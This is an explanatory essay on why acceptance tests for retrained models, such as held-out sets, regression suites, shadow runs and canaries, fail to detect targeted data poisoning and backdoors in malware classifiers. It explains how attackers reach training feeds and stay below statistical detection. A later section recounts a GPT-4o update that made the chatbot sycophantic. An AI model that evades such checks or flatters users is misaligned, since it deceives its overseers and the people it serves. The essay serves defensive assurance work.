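# Acceptance testing of retrained models and why it misses targeted data poisoning

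## Retraining, promotion gates and data poisoning

Organisations that run machine-learning models usually train new versions on newer data to replace the old ones, some a couple of times a year and others every week. The newly trained model awaiting approval is called the candidate, and the model now in service is called the incumbent. A promotion gate is a test or set of tests that the candidate must pass before it replaces the incumbent.

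Such gates are good at catching accidents that make the new model generally worse, such as a broken data feed or a batch of careless labels. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately tampers with training data to change the trained model's behaviour. The change may be very narrow, such as a wrong answer about one kind of file, and a candidate with such a change can still do everything else as well as the incumbent.

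### Why models need fresh data

The main reason for retraining is concept drift, in which real data gradually moves away from the data the model was trained on. Drift is severe in malware detection because malware developers change their programs on purpose. The paper *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they submit early versions to public scanning tools and keep editing until nothing flags the file.

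In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared three retraining policies on files from five families of Android malware (a family is a group of related malicious programs), ordered by date from 2005 to 2020. One model was trained once, another was retrained on every new batch of 50 files, and a third was retrained only when a statistical detector reported drift. Retraining on detected drift was almost as accurate as constant retraining, with far fewer training runs, and much more accurate than never retraining. The reported accuracies are optimistic because they tuned their models on the test files, but they did so under all three policies, so the comparison is still usable.

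*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) quotes an industry estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day. That is far too many for analysts to read by hand, so security vendors have automated both the collection of samples and the retraining of models.

Other systems take in new data from the people and machines they serve. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations with its users and picked up offensive statements from them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) counts this as poisoning in practice. Operators of industrial plants retrain their attack detectors on signals recorded during normal operation, because the signals drift as the plant ages.

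### One turn of the cycle

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems in production, describes the retraining routine in detail. A team may start a new round on a schedule, when new data arrive, when performance drops or when the data drift. At an anti-malware vendor, a round goes roughly as follows.

The vendor collects files from commercial feeds and its customers' machines and labels each one malicious or benign. The labels usually come from other products. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset of 3.2 million files, each scanned a second time at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labeled a file benign if no antivirus product flagged it on the second scan and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the files in between. Labels like these record the products' later verdicts, and a person may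 never have examined the file.

After training the candidate, the vendor scores it on a held-out set (labelled examples kept out of training) and compares the score with the incumbent's. Google Cloud also recommends checking that performance is consistent across segments of the data. Many teams add a regression suite (a fixed list of cases that every version must get right), a shadow deployment (the candidate runs on live inputs while only the incumbent's outputs count) or a canary rollout (the candidate serves a small share of live traffic first). If the candidate passes, the vendor promotes and monitors it. The pipeline keeps a pointer to the previous model so that the vendor can roll back.

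The guide's automated pipeline checks incoming data before training. It halts if the format is wrong, for example when an expected field is missing, but retrains if the values shift markedly. This matters for security because a surge of unfamiliar files can trigger retraining on those files. Attackers can also target the drift detector that makes this decision. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied the detector and classifier together and found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the detector.

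### Where an outsider can reach the data

An attacker can poison a malware classifier's training data without breaking into any system. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain that vendors usually get files from threat-intelligence platforms, which accept uploads from any user, run a pool of antivirus engines over them and pass the files and labels on. Vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is so varied that they cannot easily gather enough of it themselves. Screening these files takes specialist staff and tools, and the number of files makes thorough screening very hard.

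Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the files but not the labels, since independent engines assign those. That assumption now looks weaker. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 13 antivirus engines to simulate a labelling service and showed that an attacker who could only submit files and read the verdicts could get those files mislabelled. Detectors trained on data that included the mislabelled files misclassified 92% of the attacker's chosen files on average, while the average F1 score on ordinary files (a measure that combines missed malware with false alarms) fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The experiment assumed that the mislabelled files reach the training set. In trials on VirusTotal, the largest public scanning service of this kind, the researchers confirmed that they could get harmless software labelled malicious, but they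 report only a potential risk of malware being labelled harmless.

Attackers can poison test sets as well as training sets, and *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) lists both attacks. If a vendor takes its held-out set from the same feed as its training data, both may contain mislabelled files, and the test will count the attacker's preferred answer as correct on those files.

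In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train on their own data and send the resulting model updates to a server, which combines them into one shared model. An attacker who controls a client can tamper with its local examples or edit the update directly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the second method "model poisoning" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A federated operator typically holds only the updates, not the training files that a central operator could go back to after an incident, and so depends more heavily on testing the combined model.

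### Kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower performance in general. Vassilev and colleagues note that monitoring standard metrics such as accuracy and recall usually detects it, because the metrics fall sharply. In the small study by Dolejš and colleagues, run on 12,500 files, the most damaging batch of malware mislabelled as benign cut a detector's accuracy from 95.8% to 92.6% and its recall, the share of malware it catches, from 94.7% to 86.0%. Any gate that compares a candidate with the incumbent ought to reject a model retrained on that batch. The other four batches left accuracy within about a quarter of a point of where it started and lowered recall by one to two points, so a gate could more easily miss them.

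Targeted poisoning, in the broad sense, is any poisoning meant to change behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen. It comes in several forms:

- A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a certain feature, the trigger, is present in the input. A malware author would poison the training data so that the model associates the trigger with harmless files, then build the trigger into new malware.
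- Single-target poisoning changes the output for one particular input or a handful, with no trigger added. The attacker has a specific file in mind and wants that file passed.
- Subpopulation poisoning changes outputs for a natural group of similar inputs, such as every member of one malware family, again without a trigger.

Definitions of targeted poisoning vary. The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" for attacks on particular samples, includes subpopulation poisoning under that heading, and lists backdoors separately. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also separates indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. A broader sense of "targeted" that includes backdoors is more convenient for studying promotion gates, because targeted, subpopulation and backdoor attacks all leave the model's answers on ordinary inputs largely unchanged.

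Poisoning also differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to an already trained model until the model gets it wrong, as the malware developers do when they edit their programs against public scanners. Evasion exploits a mistake the model already makes, so even a perfectly clean training set doesn't protect against it, whereas poisoning introduces the mistake through the training data. Backdoor attacks combine the two, because the attacker must influence the training data and later add the trigger to the input.

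Researchers score a targeted attack by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs that the attacker has not chosen or altered. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Severi and colleagues define an ideal backdoor by comparing F, the classifier that clean training would have produced, with F_b, the backdoored one. On clean inputs X, F_b(X) = F(X). On inputs X_b that carry the trigger, F gives the true label y, while F_b gives the attacker's label y_b. The two models therefore have the same clean accuracy, and the attack success rate is 100%. Real attacks fall short of this ideal to varying degrees.

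### A malware classifier retrained every week

In this invented example, a vendor runs a classifier that labels files "malicious" or "benign". The vendor retrains it weekly on fresh files from public feeds and tests each candidate before promotion. Versions trained on unpoisoned data are 95% accurate, close to the 95.8% of the unpoisoned detector in the study by Dolejš and colleagues. The right-hand column below assumes that live traffic resembles the held-out set.

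| Quantity | Value | What it comes to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out set | 10,000 labelled files | 500 errors at 95% accuracy |
| Live traffic | 1 million requests a day | 50,000 errors a day |
| Churn between clean versions | 2% | 200 held-out files; 20,000 requests a day |
| Canary rollout | 5% of traffic for seven days | 350,000 requests, about 7,000 of them answered differently from the incumbent |

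Because the canary lasts as long as the retraining interval, the next candidate is ready just as the current one finishes its trial.

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions of a model disagree, even when neither is poisoned. The versions' accuracies limit churn but don't determine it. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) notes that two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% may disagree on as little as 1% of inputs or as much as 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, so two versions with 95% accuracy could disagree on between 0% and 10% of inputs. The 2% in the example is an assumption within that range.

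With only two possible answers, one version must be right wherever the two disagree. If both are 95% accurate, the 200 disagreements in the held-out set split evenly, so the candidate corrects 100 of the incumbent's mistakes and makes 100 new ones. That many new mistakes is therefore not unusual. As *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out, anyone who runs both models on the same traffic can observe the disagreements directly, so labels are needed only to determine which of them are new mistakes.

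The attacker in the example writes malware and wants the classifier to pass their own malware family as harmless. This goal is realistic. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's work, and that a backdoor confined to one author's files leaves a smaller footprint in the model. The attacker can submit files to the feeds the vendor uses but has no access to the vendor's training code or machines.

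Malware families account for very different amounts of traffic. Of the 6,787 families that Joyce and colleagues identified in their training and test files, 12 had more than 10,000 files each and together made up about a third of all the malware. Another 3,124 families had five files or fewer.

In safety engineering, an assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. The claim is a definite statement that could be false, such as "this candidate detects every malware family at least as well as the incumbent does". The vendor's evidence here is a score on 10,000 files and a week of canary traffic without incident. A defeater is a reason why the claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might fail. For example, the held-out set might contain no files from the attacker's family, or its labels might come from the same engines the attacker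 has fooled.

Suppose this week's candidate scores 95.1%, passes its canary without incident and goes into full service. What has the vendor learned about this attacker from the tests?

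## What held-out tests, regression suites, shadow runs and canary rollouts measure

The vendor's score of 95.1% estimates how often the candidate answers correctly on files like those in the held-out set. An uneventful week of canary rollout is evidence that a few monitored quantities stayed steady among the customers who received the new model. Neither measures how the candidate treats the attacker's malware family, though both may be relevant to it.

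In *TFX*, Baylor, Breck and colleagues (2017) describe a platform on which Google teams train, test and serve models. They call a model good if it is "safe to serve" and has the desired prediction quality. "Safe" here refers to stability, not to protection from attackers. The model must load without crashing the servers, cope with bad inputs and not use too much memory or processor time. The team had run into models that the servers could not use because they had been trained with a newer software library than the servers had.

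### The held-out test

The vendor counts the candidate's correct answers on the held-out set. If the candidate's true accuracy is p and the set holds n independently drawn files, the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 files, the interval is ±0.43 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 40,000 files. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which files were sampled, not for bias from wrong labels or out-of-date files, however large.

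TFX compares every new model with a fixed threshold and with a baseline, such as the model now in production. If the model fails either comparison, TFX alerts the team instead of deploying it. The two comparisons catch different faults. For example, a fixed threshold of 94% would pass a new model that scored 94.1%, even if the production model had scored 95.8% a week earlier, but a comparison with the production model would catch the drop.

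Comparing two versions on the same files is also more precise than comparing their scores on separate sets, because the vendor can ignore every file on which the versions agree. With 2% churn, 200 of the n = 10,000 files remain. If the candidate is right on b of them and the incumbent on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n when b and c are close. That gives an interval of ±0.28 points, compared with ±0.60 if the vendor had tested each version on its own set of 10,000 files. If the incumbent scored 95.0%, this week's candidate corrected 105 of its mistakes and made 95 new ones, a lead of ten files that could easily be chance.

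The vendor also has to decide how much worse than the incumbent a candidate may score and still pass. Requiring a score at least as high as the incumbent's would reject about half of the candidates that are exactly as good. The vendor can avoid this by allowing a margin, say half a point, and passing any candidate whose interval for the difference stays above −0.5. But small losses can then add up. A candidate that scores 0.2 points below its predecessor passes, since the interval reaches down only to −0.48, and ten such steps would take accuracy from 95% to 93%. A fixed threshold of 94% would reject the sixth such candidate, which is a good reason to use both rules.

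How strict acceptance limits can be depends partly on how many alerts people will tolerate. Baylor and colleagues found that when training data change constantly, it is hard to tell expected variation from a fault, and tight limits produce so many alerts that teams start to ignore them. In their experience, most bugs changed the quality metrics dramatically, so loose limits caught them. More important for poisoning, they add that this experience has a strong selection bias, because they may never have noticed subtler problems.

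Held-out tests are good at catching large, general faults. At Google Play, comparing new models with the production model kept teams from accidentally releasing half-trained models after system failures. Held-out tests would also detect mislabelling on the scale of the worst batch in the study by Dolejš and colleagues, since its effect would be many times the margin of error.

All this assumes that the held-out files resemble those the model will process in production and that their labels are right. Baylor and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail without an attacker. If the training data accidentally include the answer as an input feature, the model learns to copy it. The model then passes validation but does badly in production, where the answer is missing. They conclude that a team has to check its data as well as its models.

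### The regression suite

A malware vendor's regression suite might list harmless system files that earlier versions wrongly quarantined and malicious files that they let through. After each incident, someone adds the file that caused it.

The result is a count of failures on the list. It has no confidence interval, because the list is not a random sample. If the candidate passes every case, the vendor knows that it handles those cases but can infer little about others.

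Ordinary software testing requires every case in a regression suite to pass, but this rule is hard to apply to retrained models because even a clean one makes some new mistakes. In the running example, a clean candidate gets 100 of the 9,500 held-out files that the incumbent got right wrong, or about 1%. If the vendor filled its suite with 1,000 ordinary files that the incumbent handles correctly, a clean candidate would fail about ten of them, and almost no candidate would pass. Even with 100 files, only about one clean candidate in three would pass. A vendor that wants a strict rule therefore has to keep the suite short or fill it with easy cases. Otherwise it has to tolerate some failures and decide which ones matter.

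Slices extend the same idea from single cases to groups. Baylor and colleagues define a slice as the data with a certain feature, such as all requests from the United States. TFX can compute metrics for each slice, because a score over the whole dataset may not reflect a small part of it. A team can then set a limit for each group and block a candidate that improves overall while getting worse for one of them.

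Per-group limits are unreliable when the groups are small. On a slice of 200 files, a score of 95% has an interval of about ±3 points, so a one-point limit would be triggered mostly by chance. Testing many slices also adds false alarms. If the vendor tests 100 malware families and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five families will fail in a typical week when nothing is wrong. The vendor can widen the limits or leave out the smallest families, but either choice weakens the check where there is least data. Nearly half of the families in EMBER2024 would be too small to score usefully.

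Regression suites and slices work well against faults that someone has seen before or has reason to expect, but a person must first add the right case to the suite or define the right slice. They will include the attacker's malware family only if an analyst has already recognised it as a family and labelled its files correctly.

### The shadow run

Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes the company's shadow runs. Its servers copy requests for the current model to the new one and log both models' predictions for later comparison. The run usually lasts days or weeks. The new model may not receive all the traffic, because Uber may log only a sample of predictions and can copy only the requests in that sample. It can also pause shadow models when its servers are under heavy load.

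Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that in 2025 shadow testing was part of more than 75% of the company's critical online uses, and that Uber planned to reach 100% by the end of that year. It also reports that Uber's platform runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month and that teams retrain many of its models daily or weekly. Nugman (2022) describes a similar practice at the delivery company DoorDash, "dark shipping", as a way to change fraud models quickly without giving up reliability.

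A shadow run measures very precisely how often the two versions disagree. With a million requests a day and 2% churn, one day of traffic gives the disagreement rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. The vendor can set a limit on this rate, but the limit must be higher than ordinary churn or every clean candidate will fail. The vendor can also set limits on errors and response times.

The shadow run gives the vendor 20,000 disagreements a day, with no indication of which version is right. Labels for live traffic arrive late, if at all. If the vendor waited 30 days for a second scan, as EMBER2024 did, it would still be waiting three weeks after a one-week shadow run ended. Its analysts could instead check a random 400 of the disagreements to estimate, within about five percentage points, how often the candidate was wrong. That sample is suited to finding common mistakes but could miss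 a rare one.

Some shadow checks don't examine individual disagreements. Uber offers its teams a flexible mode, where they write their own comparisons, and an automatic mode, which mainly checks for drift in the predictions. Drift checks that compare only the overall pattern of outputs can miss changes that cancel out. If the candidate starts flagging 10,000 files a day as malicious and stops flagging 10,000 others, the share of files flagged stays the same.

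Shadow runs are especially useful for finding differences between the training data and the live system. When the Google Play team compared its serving logs with training data from the same day, it found several features that were always present in training and always missing from the logs. Fixing this increased installs from the store's main page by 2%. The team didn't need a shadow run to find the mismatch, but one would expose a candidate model to it before anyone relied on the model's answers. A held-out test on stored training data would not, because that data includes all the features.

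The vendor assumes that traffic during a shadow run resembles later traffic and that someone will examine the important disagreements between the old and new models. Malware released after the run will not appear in its logs.

### The canary rollout

During a canary rollout, the vendor compares the requests that the candidate answers with those that the incumbent answers, using measures such as errors, customer complaints and the share of files flagged. Because some customers now receive the candidate's answers, the vendor can see effects that a shadow run can't produce, such as customers switching the product off, but any mistakes also affect those customers. Baylor and colleagues use "canary" more narrowly, for a simple check that a model is safe to serve, and they warn that this check does not catch every error.

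The main statistical question is how small a change the comparison can detect. Uber's *Building Automated Feature Rollouts on Robust Regression Analysis* describes a system for releasing new app features, but the same statistics apply to models. Uber sets a threshold for each metric and tests whether the difference between people with and without the feature exceeds it. Because the test is sequential, the system can check the results continuously without raising the rate of false alarms. It turns the feature off if it finds a harmful change and otherwise continues the rollout.

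Uber calculates that, for a metric averaging about 0.8, it needs at least 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident that there is no change larger than 3%. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of this threshold, so a threshold of 1.5% would take about 72,000 users and one of 0.3% about 1.8 million.

In one week, the vendor in the example has 350,000 canary requests and 6.65 million requests answered by the incumbent. Suppose the vendor monitors the share of files flagged as malicious, normally 10%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The smallest change it would have a 90% chance of detecting is about 0.17 percentage points, or 590 requests in the canary group. If the candidate wrongly passed 200 malicious files that week, the comparison would miss the change about 80% of the time. These estimates treat requests as independent, but files arrive in clusters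 from the same customers, so the actual sensitivity is lower.

Many automatic limits apply only to system health. Uber first rolls out a model to a small share of traffic and monitors both system health and prediction quality, but the triggers it names for automatic rollback are error rates, response times and processor use. A model that gives a wrong answer quickly and without crashing will not set off any of these triggers.

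Uber also gives each group of related models a safety score, which combines the share of models evaluated offline in the past 30 days, the share of deployments tested in shadow, unit test coverage and the share of models with active performance monitoring. The score is a sensible way to get teams to run these checks, but it records only whether they ran them, so a model can do poorly on any of the checks and still have a high score. Uber tracks accuracy and drift separately.

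Canary rollouts are best at catching faults that affect many requests or show up in monitored metrics soon after release. They depend on harm appearing in those metrics, within the canary group and before the trial ends. An attacker who can wait may hold back the new malware until the trial is over.

### Acceptance criteria fixed in advance

In the examples so far, the organisation that trains the model also sets its pass rules and can change them. Medical regulators are stricter. In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would make frequent retraining impractical. A manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the tests for each one and the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and changes that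 follow the plan then need no further application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

In the December 2024 version of that guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers specify the study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each change in advance. They should compare the updated device with both the last version and the original, because small losses within the allowed margin can add up over successive updates. If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the change. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August 2025 version also lists acceptance criteria, along with a check that a change does not degrade other aspects of performance.

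In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software raises an alarm when a hospital patient is becoming unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the manufacturer's plan, the retrained software must give significantly fewer false alarms and keep its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original device's. The check on sensitivity is called a non-inferiority test. Without it, the manufacturer could cut false alarms by making the software less sensitive.

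Manufacturers already use such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a survey of authorisations in 2024, counts 28 plans among 168 devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the developers had to show that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

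Other countries may follow a similar pattern. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), recommends acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and appropriate to the risk, and a mechanism to keep failed changes out of use. The document is not itself binding.

Fixing the rules in advance prevents a manufacturer from choosing a more flattering metric after seeing the results, or from skipping the test during a busy week. Under US law, departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell. At Google, by contrast, no product team asked for TFX's validation feature when it first appeared, and few turned it on until they had a failure that it would have prevented.

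The FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set that they use repeatedly, since a team that keeps choosing whichever model does best on the same files will end up with an inflated score. It also asks what controls prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect performance. This second question is about poisoning, and a manufacturer cannot answer it with a good test result because it concerns access to the data. Criteria fixed in advance also do not help with a fault that nobody thought to include.

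### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had this kind of fault, though no attacker was involved. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

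Before a release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Its experts talked to the model, and other tests checked for dangerous behaviour. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, much like a canary rollout. The company looked at these users' ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

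The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

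The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

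A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Sycophancy can make people rate a model more highly, so adding users would only have made a misleading estimate more precise. Using thumbs ratings both in training and as one of the test's measures added to the problem.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. These changes are reasonable for a fault the company has already identified. The episode is weaker evidence about targeted poisoning, because the sycophancy was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days of release. Far fewer people would have reason to complain about wrong answers confined to one malware family.

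### The four gates compared

The descriptions below assume that the team runs each gate properly and acts on the result.

| Gate | What it estimates | Faults it catches well | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out test | Average accuracy on files like those in the set, to within ±0.43 points at 95% on 10,000 files | Broken data feeds, half-trained models, widespread mislabelling | The files resemble future traffic, and their labels are right |
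| Regression suite and slices | Failures on a fixed list; performance in defined groups | Repeats of past mistakes; losses in large, known groups | Someone has already listed the case or defined the group |
| Shadow run | How often the candidate and incumbent disagree on live requests | Missing live features, crashes, slow responses, unusually high disagreement | Traffic during the run is typical, and someone can find out which version is right |
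| Canary rollout | Changes in monitored metrics when the candidate's answers count | Faults that affect many requests or quickly change customers' behaviour | The harm shows up in those metrics before the trial ends |

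## Why a change confined to few inputs leaves test scores unchanged

All four gates judge the candidate mainly on ordinary files. If poisoning changes its answers only on files that hardly ever turn up in ordinary traffic, the scores barely reflect the change. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The test inputs are a random sample of ordinary use.
2. The affected region, meaning the set of inputs on which the poisoning changes the model's output as the attacker intended, has a tiny probability p in ordinary use.
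3. The model can learn the unwanted behaviour without disturbing the rest. Outside the affected region, its answers change on only a small share q of ordinary inputs.
4. Therefore the poisoned model scores almost the same as it would have scored without the poison.

A short derivation shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether the premises are true depends on the vendor's tests and the attacker's skill.

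### The p + q bound

Let F_b be the poisoned model and F its clean counterpart, the model that the same training would have produced without the attacker's files. An input that both models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. Therefore:

error(F_b) − error(F) = P(F_b wrong, F right) − P(F wrong, F_b right)

Both terms on the right count only inputs on which the two models disagree, so neither can be larger than the total probability of disagreement. That total is p for the affected region plus q for the side effects, which gives the bound:

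|error(F_b) − error(F)| ≤ p + q

Suppose the attacker's files make up 1 in 100,000 requests, or ten of the vendor's million requests a day, and the poisoned model gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy then falls by at most 0.001 percentage points, so a candidate that would have scored 95.1% scores no lower than 95.099%.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity in its definition of a backdoor. An attacker replaces a function f with another, f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but may differ on a random input with probability at most ε. This ε corresponds to p + q, and any backdoor that meets the definition changes accuracy by at most ε.

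### How many tests would include an affected input

If a random test input has probability p of landing in the affected region, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one lands in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 100,000, the vendor's 10,000 held-out files have a 9.5% chance of including at least one affected file.

To raise that chance to 95%, the vendor needs (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. That is about 300,000 labelled files, thirty times as many as the vendor has.

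Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse and call it the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in n trials, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, describes using the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that nobody observed in a trial. If the vendor tested 10,000 files and found none affected, it could conclude only that p is probably below 3 in 10,000. Up to 300 requests a day could still be affected, thirty times as many as the attacker in the example needs.

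Even this limit is too favourable to the vendor, because it assumes that someone would recognise an affected file. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find zero events to ask how thoroughly those events were looked for. A doctor can usually see that a patient in a trial has had a seizure. But at 95.1% accuracy the vendor sees 490 wrong answers, or 491 if the set happens to include one of the attacker's files, and nothing distinguishes the extra error from the rest. To apply the rule of three, analysts would have to investigate every error and rule out poisoning as its cause.

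A larger test set doesn't remove this difficulty. In a test set of 300,000 files, the vendor should expect three affected files among about 15,000 ordinary errors, and chance alone makes the number of errors vary by more than 200 in either direction.

### Churn and the comparison with the incumbent

Comparing the candidate with the incumbent file by file would let the vendor remove the ordinary errors that both versions make, but not the churn, the disagreements that occur even between clean models. In published measurements, churn is far higher than any plausible p.

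Some churn comes from randomness in training. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Google researchers trained the same image classifiers repeatedly on identical data. When they also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, churn fell to zero on ordinary processors. Some remained on graphics processors because they don't repeat calculations exactly.

New data also cause churn. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), Prastalo and Jablonka trained models on random resamples of the same training set and compared them in pairs. They did this for nine chemistry tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule will block a certain enzyme. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), Sheng and Lu found larger changes between older and newer releases from four families of language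 models.

| What differed between the two models | Test | Accuracy | Changed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training randomness (*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*) | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 94%, varying by about 0.1 points | 5.7% |
| Training randomness (same source) | ImageNet, larger photographs | 76%, varying by about 0.1 points | 15.2% |
| Graphics processor only (same source, smaller model) | CIFAR-10 | 92%, varying by about 0.1 points | 3.7% |
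| Resampled training data (Prastalo and Jablonka) | Nine chemistry tasks | Average gap of 1.3 to 4.2 points | 8.0% to 21.8% |
| New release, Llama 3 to 3.1 (Sheng and Lu) | MMLU-Pro, 3,000 exam questions | Down 0.6 points | 29.1% of previously right answers became wrong |

In the Llama comparison, the new model failed 277 of the 951 questions the old model had answered correctly and corrected about 260 of the old model's mistakes, so the two effects almost cancelled. The chemistry figures come from training sets of at most 4,658 molecules and may not carry over to a vendor with millions of files. Still, the 2% churn in the running example looks low compared with all of these results. It produces disagreements on 200 files in the held-out set, and the attacker contributes an average of 0.1 files to that number.

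There is also a problem that no amount of test data would fix. The p + q bound compares the poisoned model with its clean counterpart, which the vendor doesn't have. The vendor's comparison mixes two differences:

candidate − incumbent = (candidate − clean counterpart) + (clean counterpart − incumbent)

The poison affects only the first bracket. The second bracket contains everything else that changed during the week, including new files, drift and the randomness of training. It can easily reach a tenth of a point, 100 times the poison's maximum contribution in the example. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.001 points against 2% churn, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the vendor would need about 2.1 billion labelled files. Even then, the test would measure only the total change, and the vendor could not tell how much of it came from the attacker.

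Randomness in training also complicates the definition of q. If the vendor removed the attacker's files and retrained on graphics processors, several per cent of the answers might change by chance. Counting all of those changes in q would make the bound correct but nearly useless. It is better to average over many training runs and, for each input outside the affected region, count only how far the poison shifts the share of runs that give each answer. The bound then applies to error rates averaged over runs, and the derivation is the same.

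To pick out the suspicious disagreements, analysts would need a signal that predicts which answers an update will spoil. Sheng and Lu found none that worked best across all tasks and updates. On the exam questions, the new model's confidence was quite informative when the researchers already knew which old answers were right. Given one spoiled answer and one intact answer, it ranked the spoiled one as riskier 82% to 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results came from ordinary regressions, whereas a poisoned model may be quite confident in an answer it was trained to give.

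Reducing churn would help somewhat. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged several models trained on different resamples, which cut churn by 40% to 54%. The same reduction would leave the vendor with roughly 100 disagreements instead of 200.

### Choosing tests instead of sampling them

Testing on a random sample of ordinary use is a deliberate choice. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues separate assessment testing from debug testing. Assessment testing estimates how often a system will fail in use. It follows the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur, and gives the probability that the system will misclassify a random input. Debug testing looks for as many failures as possible, wherever they are.

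When a vendor chooses tests to look for failures, the chance of finding the change depends on the affected region's share of those tests, which can be much larger than p, the region's share of traffic. Suppose the vendor tests 50 correctly labelled files from every malware family it knows. If the attacker's family is among them, the tests include 50 affected files, however rare the family is in traffic. The vendor would immediately notice a model that passes most of those files as harmless.

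This objection holds for subpopulation poisoning, which testing can detect if the vendor knows the group and has enough files from it. Many of the small families in EMBER2024 would have too few. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, so even if the model classified all 50 test files from a family correctly, its failure rate on that family could still be as high as 6%. If a family has no test files, testing puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

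Backdoors are much harder to find this way because the tester has to guess the trigger. If a classifier uses 1,000 features and the trigger is three of them set to particular values, there are about 166 million possible sets of three, too many to test one by one even before counting the values.

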